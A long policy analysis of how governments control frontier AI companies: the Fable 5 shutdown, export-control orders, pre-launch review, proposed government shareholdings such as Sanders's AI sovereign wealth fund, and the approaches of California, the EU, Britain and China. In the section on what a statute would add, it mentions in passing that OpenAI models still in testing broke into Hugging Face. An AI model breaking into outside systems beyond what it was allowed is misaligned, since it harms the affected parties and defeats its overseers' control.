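Uncertainty is much of the reason a company might accept review before launch. When Fable 5 was shut down on 12 June, nobody at Anthropic knew whether the shutdown would last three weeks or a year, and customers who relied on the model lost it overnight. A predictable month's delay would be much easier to plan for. Fable 5 was unavailable for less than the 30 days that a review can take, however, so a company that cared only about the length of the delay might prefer to launch first and argue later.

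The government can therefore get compliance without publishing criteria or defending its reasons. Lin could judge the Pentagon's reasons because the 2010 law made Hegseth put them in writing. Export controls are harder to challenge because the Export Control Reform Act exempts most decisions under it from the Administrative Procedure Act. That act lets courts strike down arbitrary decisions, and Anthropic's successful case in California relied partly on it. A company could still argue that an export order violated the Constitution, but it would have to prove that without published reasons.

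### The danger of political punishment

The Cato Institute objects that a president could use these powers against a company because of its opinions or those its model expresses. No statute limits the powers to models with dangerous abilities, so officials could call a model unsafe because they thought it "too woke" or disagreed with its answers. The Federal Trade Commission also intends to treat some ideological bias in AI as a deceptive practice.

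Lin's ruling is the best evidence for this worry, since she found that officials wanted to make a public example of Anthropic for its "arrogance". The Washington court disagreed about the motive in the case before it. For the Fable 5 order, there is only suspicion of a similar motive. Just Security reports that some people saw the order as more hostility towards Anthropic, and that the Commerce Department could settle the question by explaining the threat and saying whether other models shared it.

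The Cato Institute overstates its case when it says that a company cannot turn to the courts. Anthropic sued the Pentagon and won in California. But the ruling came six months after Trump's post, and by then agencies across the government had stopped using Claude. A company whose main product was offline would be under great pressure to settle before a ruling.

The administration can reply that it needs to act quickly. It can stop a model in an afternoon by sending a letter, while Congress has spent months on bills without passing one. And if officials really had found a dangerous flaw in Fable 5, explaining it publicly might have taught criminals to exploit it.

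That is a good reason to keep some evidence secret for a time, but not the legal basis of an order or the standard a company must meet. Just Security points out that the Commerce Department may have no alternative to private orders for individual companies unless the government accepts broader safety regulation. By rejecting rules as too burdensome, the administration left itself with a method that is harder for companies to predict.

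### Improving the review without a new law

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the June order for letting the NSA director both set the threshold and decide which models meet it, because nobody outside the process can catch a mistake. It proposes that the Pentagon appoint outside assessors from government-funded research centres, such as the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's Lincoln Laboratory. These centres already have secure buildings and staff, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on AI companies for money. Officials would still make the final decision.

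The proposal would also have the National Institute of Standards and Technology publish criteria for trusted partners. A hospital or a bank could then see why it did or did not get early access to a powerful model, and officials would find it harder to reward their friends.

Both changes would help, and the president could make them without Congress. But the assessors would rely on the Pentagon for contracts, so they could be uncomfortable clearing a company it had blacklisted. They would also check technical judgements, not motives. And the changes would cover only the review in the June order, so the Commerce Department could still restrict a model that had passed.

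### What a statute would add or remove

A licensing statute could set deadlines for officials and published criteria that apply to every company, require written reasons for refusing a model, and create a right to appeal. Anthropic asked for something like this on the day it switched off Fable 5. It said the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

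A statute could also reach risks that the present methods miss. Federal purchasing power affects only companies that want government work, and export controls apply only where foreigners have access. The 30-day review covers models that a developer is about to share with partners, but the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July were still in testing. The informal approach depends on the president wanting to use it. Trump has dismissed warnings about AI as hoaxes, so a company on good terms with him might face little scrutiny.

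In return, companies would lose the legal right to refuse a review, and officials would lose some speed and discretion. Congress could keep a limited emergency power for officials to suspend a model immediately, provided that they gave the company written reasons within a fixed time and a judge could examine the secret evidence in private.

A statute alone would not remove the informal powers. If Congress created a licence but left export law unchanged, a licensed company could still get a letter from the Commerce Department three days after launch. The new law would have to require new evidence of danger before officials could restrict a model that has passed. It would also need to set consequences for ignoring the procedure, because the Washington court let the Pentagon's ban stand even though the Pentagon had skipped required steps. Making such bans void would give officials a much stronger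 reason to follow the rules.

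## What changes when the government owns shares in the companies it regulates?

In its disputes with Anthropic, the Trump administration relied on its powers as a customer and an export controller. If the government also owned shares in AI companies, it would share in their profits, which would give it a reason to regulate them less strictly. It might also have a vote in their decisions, which it could use to make them safer without passing a law.

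### Sanders's bill, the Intel deal and OpenAI's offer

Senator Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* on 18 June 2026, three months before his bill to ban superintelligence. A sovereign wealth fund is a collection of investments that a government owns. The bill would tax companies that take in more than $200 million a year from AI data centres, AI chips and equipment, advanced robotics, or models trained with 10²⁵ or more operations. The companies would have to pay the tax in shares, which would give the Treasury half of each company.

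*An End to AI Competition*, by the centre-right think tank American Action Forum, gives the example of a company with 100 shares, which would have to create another 100 for the government. Investors would keep all their shares, but each would be worth about half as much.

Sanders calls this a one-time tax, but a company that later issued shares, even to pay its staff, would have to give the government an equal number, so the government's stake would stay at 50% and private owners would absorb all the dilution. A company that underpaid the tax would face a penalty that could raise the government's stake to 60% or more.

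Companies with other lines of business would have 90 days to separate them from AI. That is a very short time for businesses as entangled as Google's or Meta's.

A new Independent Commission for Democratic AI, inside the Treasury, would vote the government's shares and put representatives on company boards. The government would hold half of every class of shares, including those with extra votes, so founders such as Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, who control their companies through such shares, could no longer count on winning every vote.

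Senator Bernie Sanders's office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that the companies involved are worth about $14 trillion in total. OpenAI and Anthropic account for less than $3 trillion of that at recent valuations, so most of the fund would be shares in other businesses, such as chipmakers.

President Trump prefers deals to nationalisation. In an interview with TIME in late September, he ruled out nationalising the leading AI companies, but when asked about taking shares in them, he said "I might" (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*). His model is the August 2025 deal with Intel, in which the government agreed to take about 9.9% of the chipmaker for $8.9 billion, mostly by converting grants that Intel was already due to receive. The government got no board seats and agreed to vote with Intel's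 board on most matters.

Sam Altman suggested government shareholdings to the US administration in early 2025. In July 2026, the Financial Times reported that he wanted every leading AI company to give a 5% stake to a public fund (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake*).

| | Sanders's bill | Intel deal | Altman's reported idea |
|---|---|---|---|
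| Government's stake | 50% | About 9.9% | 5% |
| What the company receives | Nothing | $8.9 billion | No payment reported |
| Government's votes | Half of every class, plus board seats | Votes with the board on most matters, no seats | Not known |
| Position in early December 2026 | Not passed, and lapses in January | In force | No deal announced |

Anthropic and the Trump administration both denied discussing a government stake in the company. The government already has stakes in 41 companies, according to a Cato Institute count in CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. In a November interview, Trump said he would have "loved" a stake in Nvidia too, but worried about legal problems such as accusations of insider trading.

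### What a safety rule would cost the state

OpenAI was seeking a valuation of about $1.4 trillion in September, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Aims for $1.4 Trillion Valuation With New Funding* (2026). It settled for $1.25 trillion in November, according to CNA's *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says*. If a new testing rule delayed its products and lowered its value by a tenth, the company would be worth $125 billion less.

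| OpenAI's value | Government's share | Value of the stake | Government's loss from the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.25 trillion | 5% | $62.5 billion | $6.25 billion |
| $1.25 trillion | 50% | $625 billion | $62.5 billion |
| $1.4 trillion | 5% | $70 billion | $7 billion |
| $1.4 trillion | 50% | $700 billion | $70 billion |

Even the smallest of these losses is more than 60 times the $100 million a year that the June draft of the Great American AI Act would have given CAISI, the government's AI testing body. In the Cato Institute commentary *Government Ownership Isn't the Answer to AI Anxiety*, Huddleston and DeHaven (2026) warn that regulators may hesitate to enforce rules that lower the value of a company the government partly owns.

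The US government already takes 21% of corporate profits in tax, so a costly safety rule that reduced those profits would lower its revenue even if it owned no shares. This makes it harder to argue that a 5% holding would corrupt an otherwise neutral regulator. But the tax treats competitors alike, while a stake in OpenAI alone would give officials a reason to favour it over Google or Anthropic when they awarded contracts or reviewed models. Altman's idea of a stake in every leading company would reduce that problem among those companies, but a small newcomer would still have to compete with companies the government partly owned.

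A larger stake can change whether a rule looks worthwhile. Suppose officials thought the testing rule would prevent $50 billion of damage to the public. With a 5% stake in OpenAI at its November value, the state would lose $6.25 billion on its shares, far less than the damage prevented. With a 50% stake, it would lose $62.5 billion, so the rule would look like a mistake.

An economist might defend the second calculation because a regulator with no shares might ignore the $125 billion that the rule would cost OpenAI's owners and become too cautious. However, some of that value would probably go to competitors as customers switched, and the country as a whole would lose much less than OpenAI did. A government that owned half of OpenAI and none of its competitors would count the whole fall in the value of its shares as a loss.

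Officials might also care more about the share price than these sums suggest, because they can see the price every day but can't see the disasters a rule prevented. The Intel stake was worth more than $50 billion by May. Trump asked Fortune magazine, "Do I get credit for it?" (Malay Mail, 2026).

### Safety from inside the boardroom

Supporters of Sanders's bill want the shareholder votes at least as much as the money. Sanders says of AI that Americans "must have the ability to slow it down". A director can ask for information that a regulator might never see, such as how much computing power a company uses for AI that designs its own successor. The board can then order a change the same week, while most of the SAFE AI Act's standards would take 18 months to come into force.

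The commission's aims would be worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. Company directors normally have to look after shareholders' interests, and investors can sue them if they don't. Under Sanders's bill, the government's directors could put the commission's aims ahead of profit without fear of being sued.

With exactly half the votes, the commission could block any proposal that needed a majority. It could usually pass its own as well, because some shareholders in any large company don't vote.

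The commission would still have trouble solving the problem that worries many supporters of regulation, which is that no company wants to slow down alone. It would own half of every major American developer, so in principle it could slow them all at once. But the bill would forbid it to vote its shares in competing companies in ways that coordinate how they compete, and a joint slowdown would almost certainly count. There is good reason for the ban. The American Action Forum points out that federal law generally stops one person from sitting on the boards of two competitors, and it doubts that anyone could enforce the bill's ban when all the government's directors would have the same aims. If Sanders wanted the commission to manage a general slowdown, he would need to add a safety exception to the bill.

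A government can also have votes without much financial interest. The US government's golden share in U.S. Steel, for example, gives it a veto over some decisions. A similar share in an AI company could let officials stop the release of a dangerous model without the government losing billions. This would be close to licensing, except that a golden share applies to one company and the government can negotiate its terms in private.

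### When the money would matter more than the votes

A government stake like the one in Intel offers profits but very little control, so it would affect regulation mainly by discouraging it. That is hard to test on this administration, because Trump already opposed AI regulation and said again in the TIME interview that it could put companies out of business. If he bought 5% of OpenAI and then rejected a safety law, nobody could tell whether the shares had made any difference.

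A later president might use the same shares differently. According to the Cato Institute's *Trump Equity Portfolio Hits 40*, Doug Farrar, a former Federal Trade Commission official, told Semafor that the government's stakes in the AI supply chain could give "leverage" to a Democrat who wanted to regulate the industry seriously. The government might, for example, threaten to push down a company's share price by selling a large holding. The threat would be less convincing because the government would lose money on the sale.

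Under Sanders's bill, the commission would have votes and legal permission to ignore profits, so its votes would probably matter more than its financial stake in dealings with any one company. The financial pressure would fall on Congress instead. The fund could pay out 5% of its value each year, which at $7 trillion is $350 billion, or a little over $1,000 for every American. A law that lowered the value of every company in the fund by a tenth would cut each person's payment by about $100 a year, and the companies would cite that loss when lobbying against the law.

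Alaska shows that politicians take such payments seriously. The state pays residents a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue, and Mike Dunleavy won the governorship in 2018 after promising a larger dividend.

The public dividend could also put pressure on the commission. The fund would have to raise the cash from company dividends or share sales. If it relied on dividends, the companies would have to pay out about $700 billion a year, because private shareholders would receive as much as the government did. Yet OpenAI expected to lose $14 billion in 2026, according to *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Commissioners who had promised the public a cheque might find it hard to vote for an expensive delay.

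### Would an independent fund keep owner and regulator apart?

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an association of mostly wealthy countries, publishes non-binding guidelines on how governments should run state-owned companies. One principle is that a government should clearly separate its role as owner from any role that affects the company's market, especially regulation. The guidelines mainly cover companies that a state controls, so a passive 5% stake would probably fall outside them. A 50% stake with board seats would raise the conflict between owning and regulating a company that the principle addresses, which is also the problem with a dual mandate.

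Sanders's commission would satisfy the principle on paper. The owner would be in the Treasury, while under three of the four main safety bills the regulator would be in the Commerce Department. Commissioners could not hold shares in AI companies, have worked for one in the previous two years, or join one for five years after leaving. They would publish their votes every quarter. These rules would protect the public from commissioners who wanted to enrich themselves, but not from a government that wanted its own investment to do well.

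The president would be in charge of both departments. The bill tries to limit his influence by making him choose commissioners from lists drawn up by the Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House, and by letting him dismiss them only for inefficiency, neglect or misconduct. That protection may not survive the Supreme Court's June ruling on independent agencies. A court would have to decide whether voting the shares to protect public safety counts as executive power, and it might well decide that it does.

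Sanders cites Norway's sovereign wealth fund as a precedent, but that fund invests only abroad, so it doesn't own the companies that Norwegian officials regulate. A closer comparison is Equinor, the Norwegian oil company, because the state owns two-thirds of it. One ministry manages the shares and a separate agency inspects offshore safety. This suggests that a state can own most of a dangerous business and still regulate it. But Norway has spent decades building a regulator that can stand up to the company, whereas the United States would be creating the owner and the regulator at about the same time.

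### Is a tax paid in shares a seizure of property?

Opponents say the bill would violate the Fifth Amendment's requirement of just compensation. Huddleston and DeHaven quote the law professor Ilya Somin, who calls taking half the stock of major companies "a pretty obvious case of confiscation" whatever Congress calls it. If a court agreed, the government would have to pay for the shares. By Sanders's estimate, the shares would cost about $7 trillion, roughly what the federal government spends in a year, and the plan would collapse.

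The bill's main legal defence is that it is drafted as an amendment to the tax code imposing an "excise tax" on AI activity. The Constitution requires Congress to divide direct taxes, including property taxes, among the states by population, which would be unworkable here, but excise taxes are exempt from that rule. American courts also rarely treat a tax as a taking, though in 1916 the Supreme Court left open the possibility that a tax could be so arbitrary that it was really confiscation.

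Opponents could object to the threshold, because a company with $199 million in AI sales would owe nothing while one with $201 million would owe half its shares. A tax that rose gradually with sales would be easier to defend.

Sanders also makes a moral argument that AI companies built their models, without payment, from books, music, journalism and conversations that millions of people created. The bill notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have proposed public wealth funds. The moral argument may persuade voters that the public deserves a share of the profits, but it doesn't settle the constitutional question. It also applies much better to companies that train chatbots than to those that make chips or robots, and the bill would tax them all at the same rate.

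### Deals that companies may not feel free to refuse

A voluntary stake avoids the Fifth Amendment problem only if the company has a real choice. Trump announced the Intel deal days after calling for the company's chief executive to resign. In the Techdirt commentary *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize* (2026), Mike Masnick describes the AI proposals as Trump demanding a cut in return for leaving companies alone. He also asks how the public would get its money, and who would bear the losses if AI shares fell. Sanders's office says the companies would. Taxpayers would indeed not owe the companies' debts, but the fund and its payments would still shrink.

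Anthropic's experience supports the suspicion about pressure. A company that knows the Commerce Department can take its model off the market has a reason to offer the government shares. But Altman raised the idea of a government stake more than a year before the Fable 5 shutdown, so OpenAI at least may see advantages in it. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The Trump-Sanders plan to nationalize AI* accuses AI companies of helping to design the system that will control them. The institute, which campaigns against regulation, expects a government that shares in profits to start directing what companies do.

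That prediction is too strong for a non-voting 5% stake, since the government has less say over Intel as a shareholder than it had over Anthropic as a customer. But it fairly describes what Sanders intends.

David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, warned in June that government ownership would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" already under way, and that a state-controlled AI could rewrite history, enforce political conformity and spy on Americans (Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders' proposal for government equity a 'stupidity tax'*). He blamed AI executives for frightening the public so badly that even some conservatives liked Sanders's plan. Huddleston and DeHaven raise a similar concern about free expression, and ask whether a stake could give the government access to what people type into chatbots.

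A user who dislikes one company's chatbot can now switch to another, but that choice would offer less protection if the same seven commissioners held half the votes in all the companies. Sanders would reply that a handful of billionaires can already shape what AI tells people, and that his commissioners would at least have to publish their votes. The bill has no rule against using the government's shares to influence what models say about politics or to obtain users' conversations, and Congress could add one without weakening the commission's power over safety.

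## How do California, the European Union, Britain and China combine public investment with rules?

A government can care whether AI companies succeed without owning shares in them. California, the European Union, Britain and China have no national AI project, but each spends public money on AI or plans to, and each has written rules for AI developers or promised to.

| | California | European Union | Britain | China |
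|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main rule for developers | Publish safety plans, report serious incidents | Document models, test the most powerful for severe risks | No law specific to frontier AI | Pass a security assessment before launch, label AI-made content |
| Who enforces it | State attorney general | The European Commission's AI Office | Nobody | Cyberspace Administration of China, with other agencies |
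| Main public investment | CalCompute, a planned computing cluster | Up to seven "AI gigafactories", or very large data centres | A testing institute, an investment fund, public supercomputers | State funds, data centres and government purchases |
| Who runs it | A consortium that nobody has appointed | EuroHPC, a joint EU and national body, with private operators | Ministers and government bodies | Ministries, local governments and state-owned companies |
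| Is one a condition of the other? | No | Only for ownership, so far | Not for model safety | Sometimes, through informal pressure |
| Early December 2026 | Rule in force, cluster unfunded | Model rules in force, other rules delayed, no gigafactory chosen | Bill promised in 2024 not introduced, spending rising | Both under way |

### California

California combined public investment and rules in a single law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. It applies to anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the most duties. Smaller developers have to publish less, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. Companies and the public can report serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and the attorney general can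 seek up to $1 million for each violation.

The other half of the law plans CalCompute, a public cloud computing cluster for AI. A 14-member consortium of academics, technology experts and others would design the cluster and then dissolve. Its report, due by 1 January 2027, must estimate the cost of building and maintaining CalCompute, suggest possible funding sources and recommend how to govern it, according to the text of the law on the legal research site CounselStack.

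California's Legislature made CalCompute, a planned computing cluster, conditional on funding that it has not provided. The UC CalCompute Coalition, which campaigns for the cluster, says the state cannot form the consortium until the Legislature funds CalCompute, and it is still asking for the money. Without the consortium, nobody can write the report due in January, so California will probably miss the deadline. The consortium's members would be paid only their expenses, so a small sum might be enough to start planning.

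California's transparency duties have nonetheless been in force since January 2026, partly because they cost the state very little. Companies pay to write the reports, while a computing cluster such as CalCompute needs money every year. Developers must publish their safety plans whether or not CalCompute exists, and obeying the law does not earn them computing time.

An earlier attempt to pair CalCompute, a public computing cluster, with safety rules failed in September 2024, when Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill. The cluster may have attracted support from universities and start-ups, but it did not prevent the veto.

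### The European Union's rules

Most of the EU's AI Act concerns what people use AI for. Companies that sell AI for high-risk purposes, such as choosing job applicants or deciding who gets a loan, will have to manage its risks, document it and keep people in charge of it. Since August 2025, a separate chapter has required developers of general-purpose models to document new models, publish a summary of their training data and have a policy for obeying copyright law. If a model took more than 10²⁵ operations to train, its developer must normally also test for severe risks and reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The European Commission's AI Office enforces this chapter, and the Commission can fine offenders up to 3% of their worldwide turnover.

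In July 2026 the EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI by 16 months for standalone systems and by a year for AI built into products. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*.

The EU did not postpone the chapter on general-purpose models, and the law firm DLA Piper (2026) stresses that those rules remain in place. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) adds that the amending law expands the AI Office's enforcement role. The law also bans AI systems that create sexual images of real people without their consent. It relaxes a smaller duty on companies, which must still take steps to help their staff understand AI well enough but no longer have to ensure that they do.

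The stated reasons for the delay differ between the European Commission's proposal and the final law. The Commission opened the explanation of its proposal with a commitment to strengthen the EU's competitiveness and lighten the burden of regulation. The final law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), opens with narrower reasons. The technical standards that companies need in order to comply were late, and so were the national authorities that would check compliance. Lawmakers concluded that compliance had become a heavier burden than they expected, and promised not to reduce the level of protection.

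Both explanations can be true. The standards were late, and a company cannot easily prove that it meets an unfinished standard. But the EU could have kept the old dates and been lenient with companies that had made an honest attempt to comply. Instead it postponed them, which suited a Commission already looking for burdens to remove.

### The EU's AI gigafactories

The European Union's public investment in AI is based on *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026), which the member states adopted in January. It defines an AI gigafactory as a facility large enough to develop and run very large models. The EU's "AI factories" are public supercomputers that can train mainly mid-range models, and a gigafactory would need at least three to four times as many advanced processors as the best of them. The regulation mentions projects in which the EU and its members develop AI models together, but its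 funding is for computers, not for a particular frontier model.

Private consortia would build and operate the gigafactories. The EU and national governments would support them by promising to buy computing time once the sites opened, according to *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) by the digital policy group Open Future. The EU's purchases cannot exceed 17% of the cost of a site's computing infrastructure, and national governments must at least match them.

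Suppose a gigafactory cost €4.5 billion, including €2.5 billion for computing equipment. The EU could promise to buy up to €425 million of computing time. If national governments matched that, the public would cover €850 million, which is 34% of the equipment cost but only 19% of the whole project. The consortium would have to find the remaining money and customers.

That has proved difficult. Only €1 billion of the planned €5 billion in EU money is available now, because the rest depends on a budget for 2028 onwards that the EU has not agreed. Potential bidders also doubt that there will be enough demand, according to Fakti's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill*. The technical requirements split the computing power equally between training models and running them, while industry experts put current demand at about 30% for training and 70% for running.

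EuroHPC has repeatedly extended the deadline for bids, which was originally 12 November. By 5 November the EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) listed deadlines in December and in February 2027. One group of bidders, which includes a Spanish consortium, now has until 30 December, according to El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE*. The Commission expects to choose winners in early 2027 and construction to start that year.

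The conditions on gigafactory funding mostly concern ownership. The company that represents a gigafactory consortium must have its headquarters in the EU and be under European control. However, global cloud companies may become the first large customers, and Open Future points out that the services they provide from the site may not be covered by its sovereignty conditions. The EU wants gigafactories so that it depends less on those companies, but it may need their business to make the gigafactories profitable.

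*EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November*, on the EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform, says that AI developed in the gigafactories "will follow EU standards" on data protection, safety, security and ethics. This may only mean that EU law applies there, as it does to any company selling AI in Europe. The AI Act largely leaves out models that have not reached the market. Contracts for computing time could help fill that gap by allowing a gigafactory to refuse to continue a training run until the developer has tested the model.

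The Commission represents the EU in EuroHPC and also contains the AI Office, so officials who enforce the rules on models work for the same institution as those who need the gigafactories to attract customers. Spain's government similarly runs an agency that supervises AI while belonging to a consortium bidding for a gigafactory. The conflict of interest is milder than under the Atomic Energy Commission's dual mandate, because the developers the AI Office watches most closely are mainly American companies that do not need a European gigafactory.

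### Britain's promised bill

The Labour Party's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", according to Bird & Bird's *Labour’s plans for AI regulation in the King’s speech*. Peter Kyle, who became technology secretary after the election, had said companies would be legally required to share their test results.

Two years later, Britain still had no AI bill. The King's Speech of May 2026, which listed the laws the government wanted to pass, did not include one (Jones, 2026, *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill*). It did include a Regulating for Growth Bill, which would let businesses test products such as AI tools under temporarily relaxed rules, according to Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook* (2026).

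Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister in July. In September more than 70 members of both houses of Parliament asked him to support the MP Alex Sobel's proposed ban on superintelligence. The government replied that a ban was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*).

The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, then said that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, so he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". His reasons were that Britain lacks the electricity and data centres to build superintelligence, and that its copyright law makes it illegal to train a frontier language model there. Breese (2026) examines both reasons in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*.

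The legal reason is weak. Breese reports that John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, said Narayan was overstating the law. A developer who copies books or pictures without permission may have to pay the copyright owners, but that is not a ban on training. Copyright law also does little about models that companies train abroad and sell in Britain. The picture agency Getty Images had to drop the training claim from its London lawsuit against Stability AI because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain.

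Narayan's point about electricity and data centres is true for now, but the government is trying to change that. It has opened large public supercomputers for AI researchers in Bristol and Cambridge, and it wants many more data centres. If Britain doesn't need a law because it lacks computing power, each new data centre strengthens the case for one.

### British money and the AI Security Institute

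Britain spends more on studying dangerous AI than on investing in AI companies. The autumn Budget included more than £415 million for AI security and £140 million for Sovereign AI, the government's programme to support British AI firms, according to *Budget Bytes* (2026) by the trade association techUK. The AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models, received another £120 million. The Sovereign AI Fund, which invests directly in British companies, received £60 million.

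In a speech on 12 October, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) defended this emphasis with the example of factory laws. He said that laws to protect child workers achieved little until Parliament created an inspectorate with four inspectors in 1833. He concluded that a state needs expert institutions as well as laws, though he also promised to "legislate wherever necessary".

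The history also supports his critics. The factory inspectors could enter a mill without the owner's consent and prosecute him. The AI Security Institute has neither power. It sees a model before release only if the developer agrees, and it recently lost some of this access. Muncaster (2026) reported in *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* that the United States had blocked access for foreign testers and that the institute had since resumed testing frontier models.

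The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, complained that the plans Narayan set out in October contained no new regulatory power, timetable or duty on developers (Woollacott, 2026, *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI*). In November a House of Commons committee reached a similar conclusion and called for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next session of Parliament (Society for Computers & Law, *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*). The MPs had heard that developers apply different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether they meet them. They wanted a regulator, separate from the institute, that could pause risky training, block a release or suspend a service.

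By then the institute's findings were changing the prime minister's mind about AI. Commentators quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* (2026) said AI had seemed largely peripheral to Burnham when he took office. After a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions and a warning letter from the institute, he told MPs that AI was at a tipping point.

In 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, published on 1 December, the prime minister announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and promised to seek an international agreement when Britain leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027. He asked companies to be open about risks and to work with the institute. His main legislative promise was to pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would make hospitals, power companies and data centres protect themselves better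 against cyberattacks. This bill is separate from the law on frontier developers that Labour promised in 2024.

### China's rules and its spending

China's binding rules on chatbots are stricter than California's in one important respect. Since August 2023, a company has had to complete a security assessment and file its model with the authorities before offering the public a service that could influence opinion, which in practice works much like a licence. Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated content with marks that people can see or hear and with hidden data in the file.

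The Cyberspace Administration, which polices the internet, led the work on China's 2023 measures, but seven government bodies issued them together, including the state planning commission and the ministries of science and industry. The measures also direct officials to encourage innovation in chips and algorithms, build public collections of training data and promote the sharing of computing power. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, has a single article that commits the state both to support AI research and infrastructure and to strengthen safety supervision. American and European lawmakers usually assign promotion and regulation to different bodies, or at least put them in different laws.

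China's government invests through state funds, including a national AI fund of about 60 billion yuan (more than $8 billion) set up in 2025. Officials also encourage state-owned companies to buy AI and build data centres. According to The Cairo Review, the current five-year plan covers government purchases of computing services, the leasing of computing power, model evaluation and risk management throughout a model's life.

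The magazine's analysis calls this combination "state steering". Officials can influence a private AI company through filing rules, data law, purchases, access to computing power and Communist Party channels, so they rarely have a reason to take it over. A takeover might also drive away the engineers and slow the work that made the company valuable. The analysis therefore predicts that Beijing would try tighter licensing, compulsory access and controls on computing power before seizing a company, even in a crisis. It describes the main danger in China as gradual over-control, while the United States risks rushed intervention after leaving companies alone for too long.

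The Chinese texts broadly support this account. The 2023 measures call for equal attention to development and security, which matches the principle of "coordinating development and security" in the analysis. But little of the steering concerns the dangers that worry supporters of the SAFE AI Act. The measures require content to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid anything that would undermine state power. They do not apply to a company that develops a model without offering it to the Chinese public, so a laboratory could train a model with dangerous hacking skills and use it internally without filing it. China's national framework on AI safety discusses people losing control of AI, but it is not binding.

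The 2023 measures also promote sharing public computing power without making a safety test a condition of access. Informal pressure may still push companies toward safety, since a company that ignored officials could expect trouble with its next filing or state contract. Outsiders would find it hard to detect such pressure or to tell whether officials used it to prevent accidents or to control speech.

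### Does public money weaken the will to regulate?

These four cases are enough to disprove a claim that investment always prevents regulation, but too few to measure a weaker effect, because the governments differ in wealth, politics and number of AI companies. China has the most state involvement of the four and the strictest control over product launches, though a government that regulates mainly to protect its own power has little reason to relax its rules for industry. California is not yet a test of that claim, since the state has spent almost nothing on its cluster.

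The EU delayed part of the AI Act in the same year that it launched the gigafactories, but probably not to protect that investment. A government with that aim would relax the duties of companies that train large models, because the gigafactories need them as customers. The EU left those duties alone and delayed the rules on uses such as hiring. The Commission also proposed the delay in autumn 2025, when no gigafactory had a contract. Both policies more likely came from the same worry about falling behind America and China.

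That worry could still become a problem later. Once the EU has promised billions of euros for computing time, a rule that drives developers away will leave public money tied up in underused computing facilities. The Commission will then have a financial interest similar to that of a government that owns shares in a company, and the AI Office will still be part of the Commission.

British ministers dropped the promised bill while they increased spending, but most of the new money went on security. That money may have made it easier to avoid a law, because ministers who have just given the AI Security Institute another £120 million can say they take the danger seriously. Over time it may make it harder to avoid one. The institute employs more than a hundred technical experts who tell ministers what new models can do, and its letter helped to alarm a prime minister who had shown little interest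 in the subject.

The kind of spending therefore matters as much as the amount, because funding for testing creates officials who find and report dangers, while funding for companies and data centres creates officials who have to explain any losses. None of the four has yet built a frontier model with public money, so they don't show how a regulator would behave if the state's own model failed a test.

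### Does public money buy power over companies?

Sitaraman and Pascal argued that a government that builds its own AI can bargain harder with private companies. Some also hope that officials can attach safety conditions to subsidies, expecting that companies will accept them to get the money.

Governments attach conditions to their support. The EU requires gigafactories to be under European control. Entrepreneur United Kingdom's *Budget puts tech ambition to the test* describes Britain's new Data Centre Covenant, which offers important data centres more help with electricity connections if they meet requirements on security, jobs, supply chains and local benefits. Britain could easily add a requirement that anyone training a frontier model at such a site must first let the AI Security Institute test it. A grid connection is also more valuable to a large AI company than a modest grant, because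 companies often wait years to be connected.

But conditions on public funding bind only those who want the money, and the leading American developers can raise far more from investors than any of these public funds could offer. In Britain, some of these companies are also helping the government. OpenAI and Anthropic will give up to £200 million in credits for their models to a new government laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). At the companies' own prices, that could be worth twice the £100 million the government is putting in. The Treasury presents the contribution as a vote of confidence in Britain, but the arrangement also gives two companies whose models the institute tests some influence over a project that ministers want to succeed.

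OpenAI, Google and Anthropic follow the EU's AI Act because they want to sell to its market of about 450 million people, and they would have done so even if the EU had never planned a gigafactory. California has similar power over these companies because they have offices, staff and customers there, so it did not need CalCompute to make them publish their safety plans.

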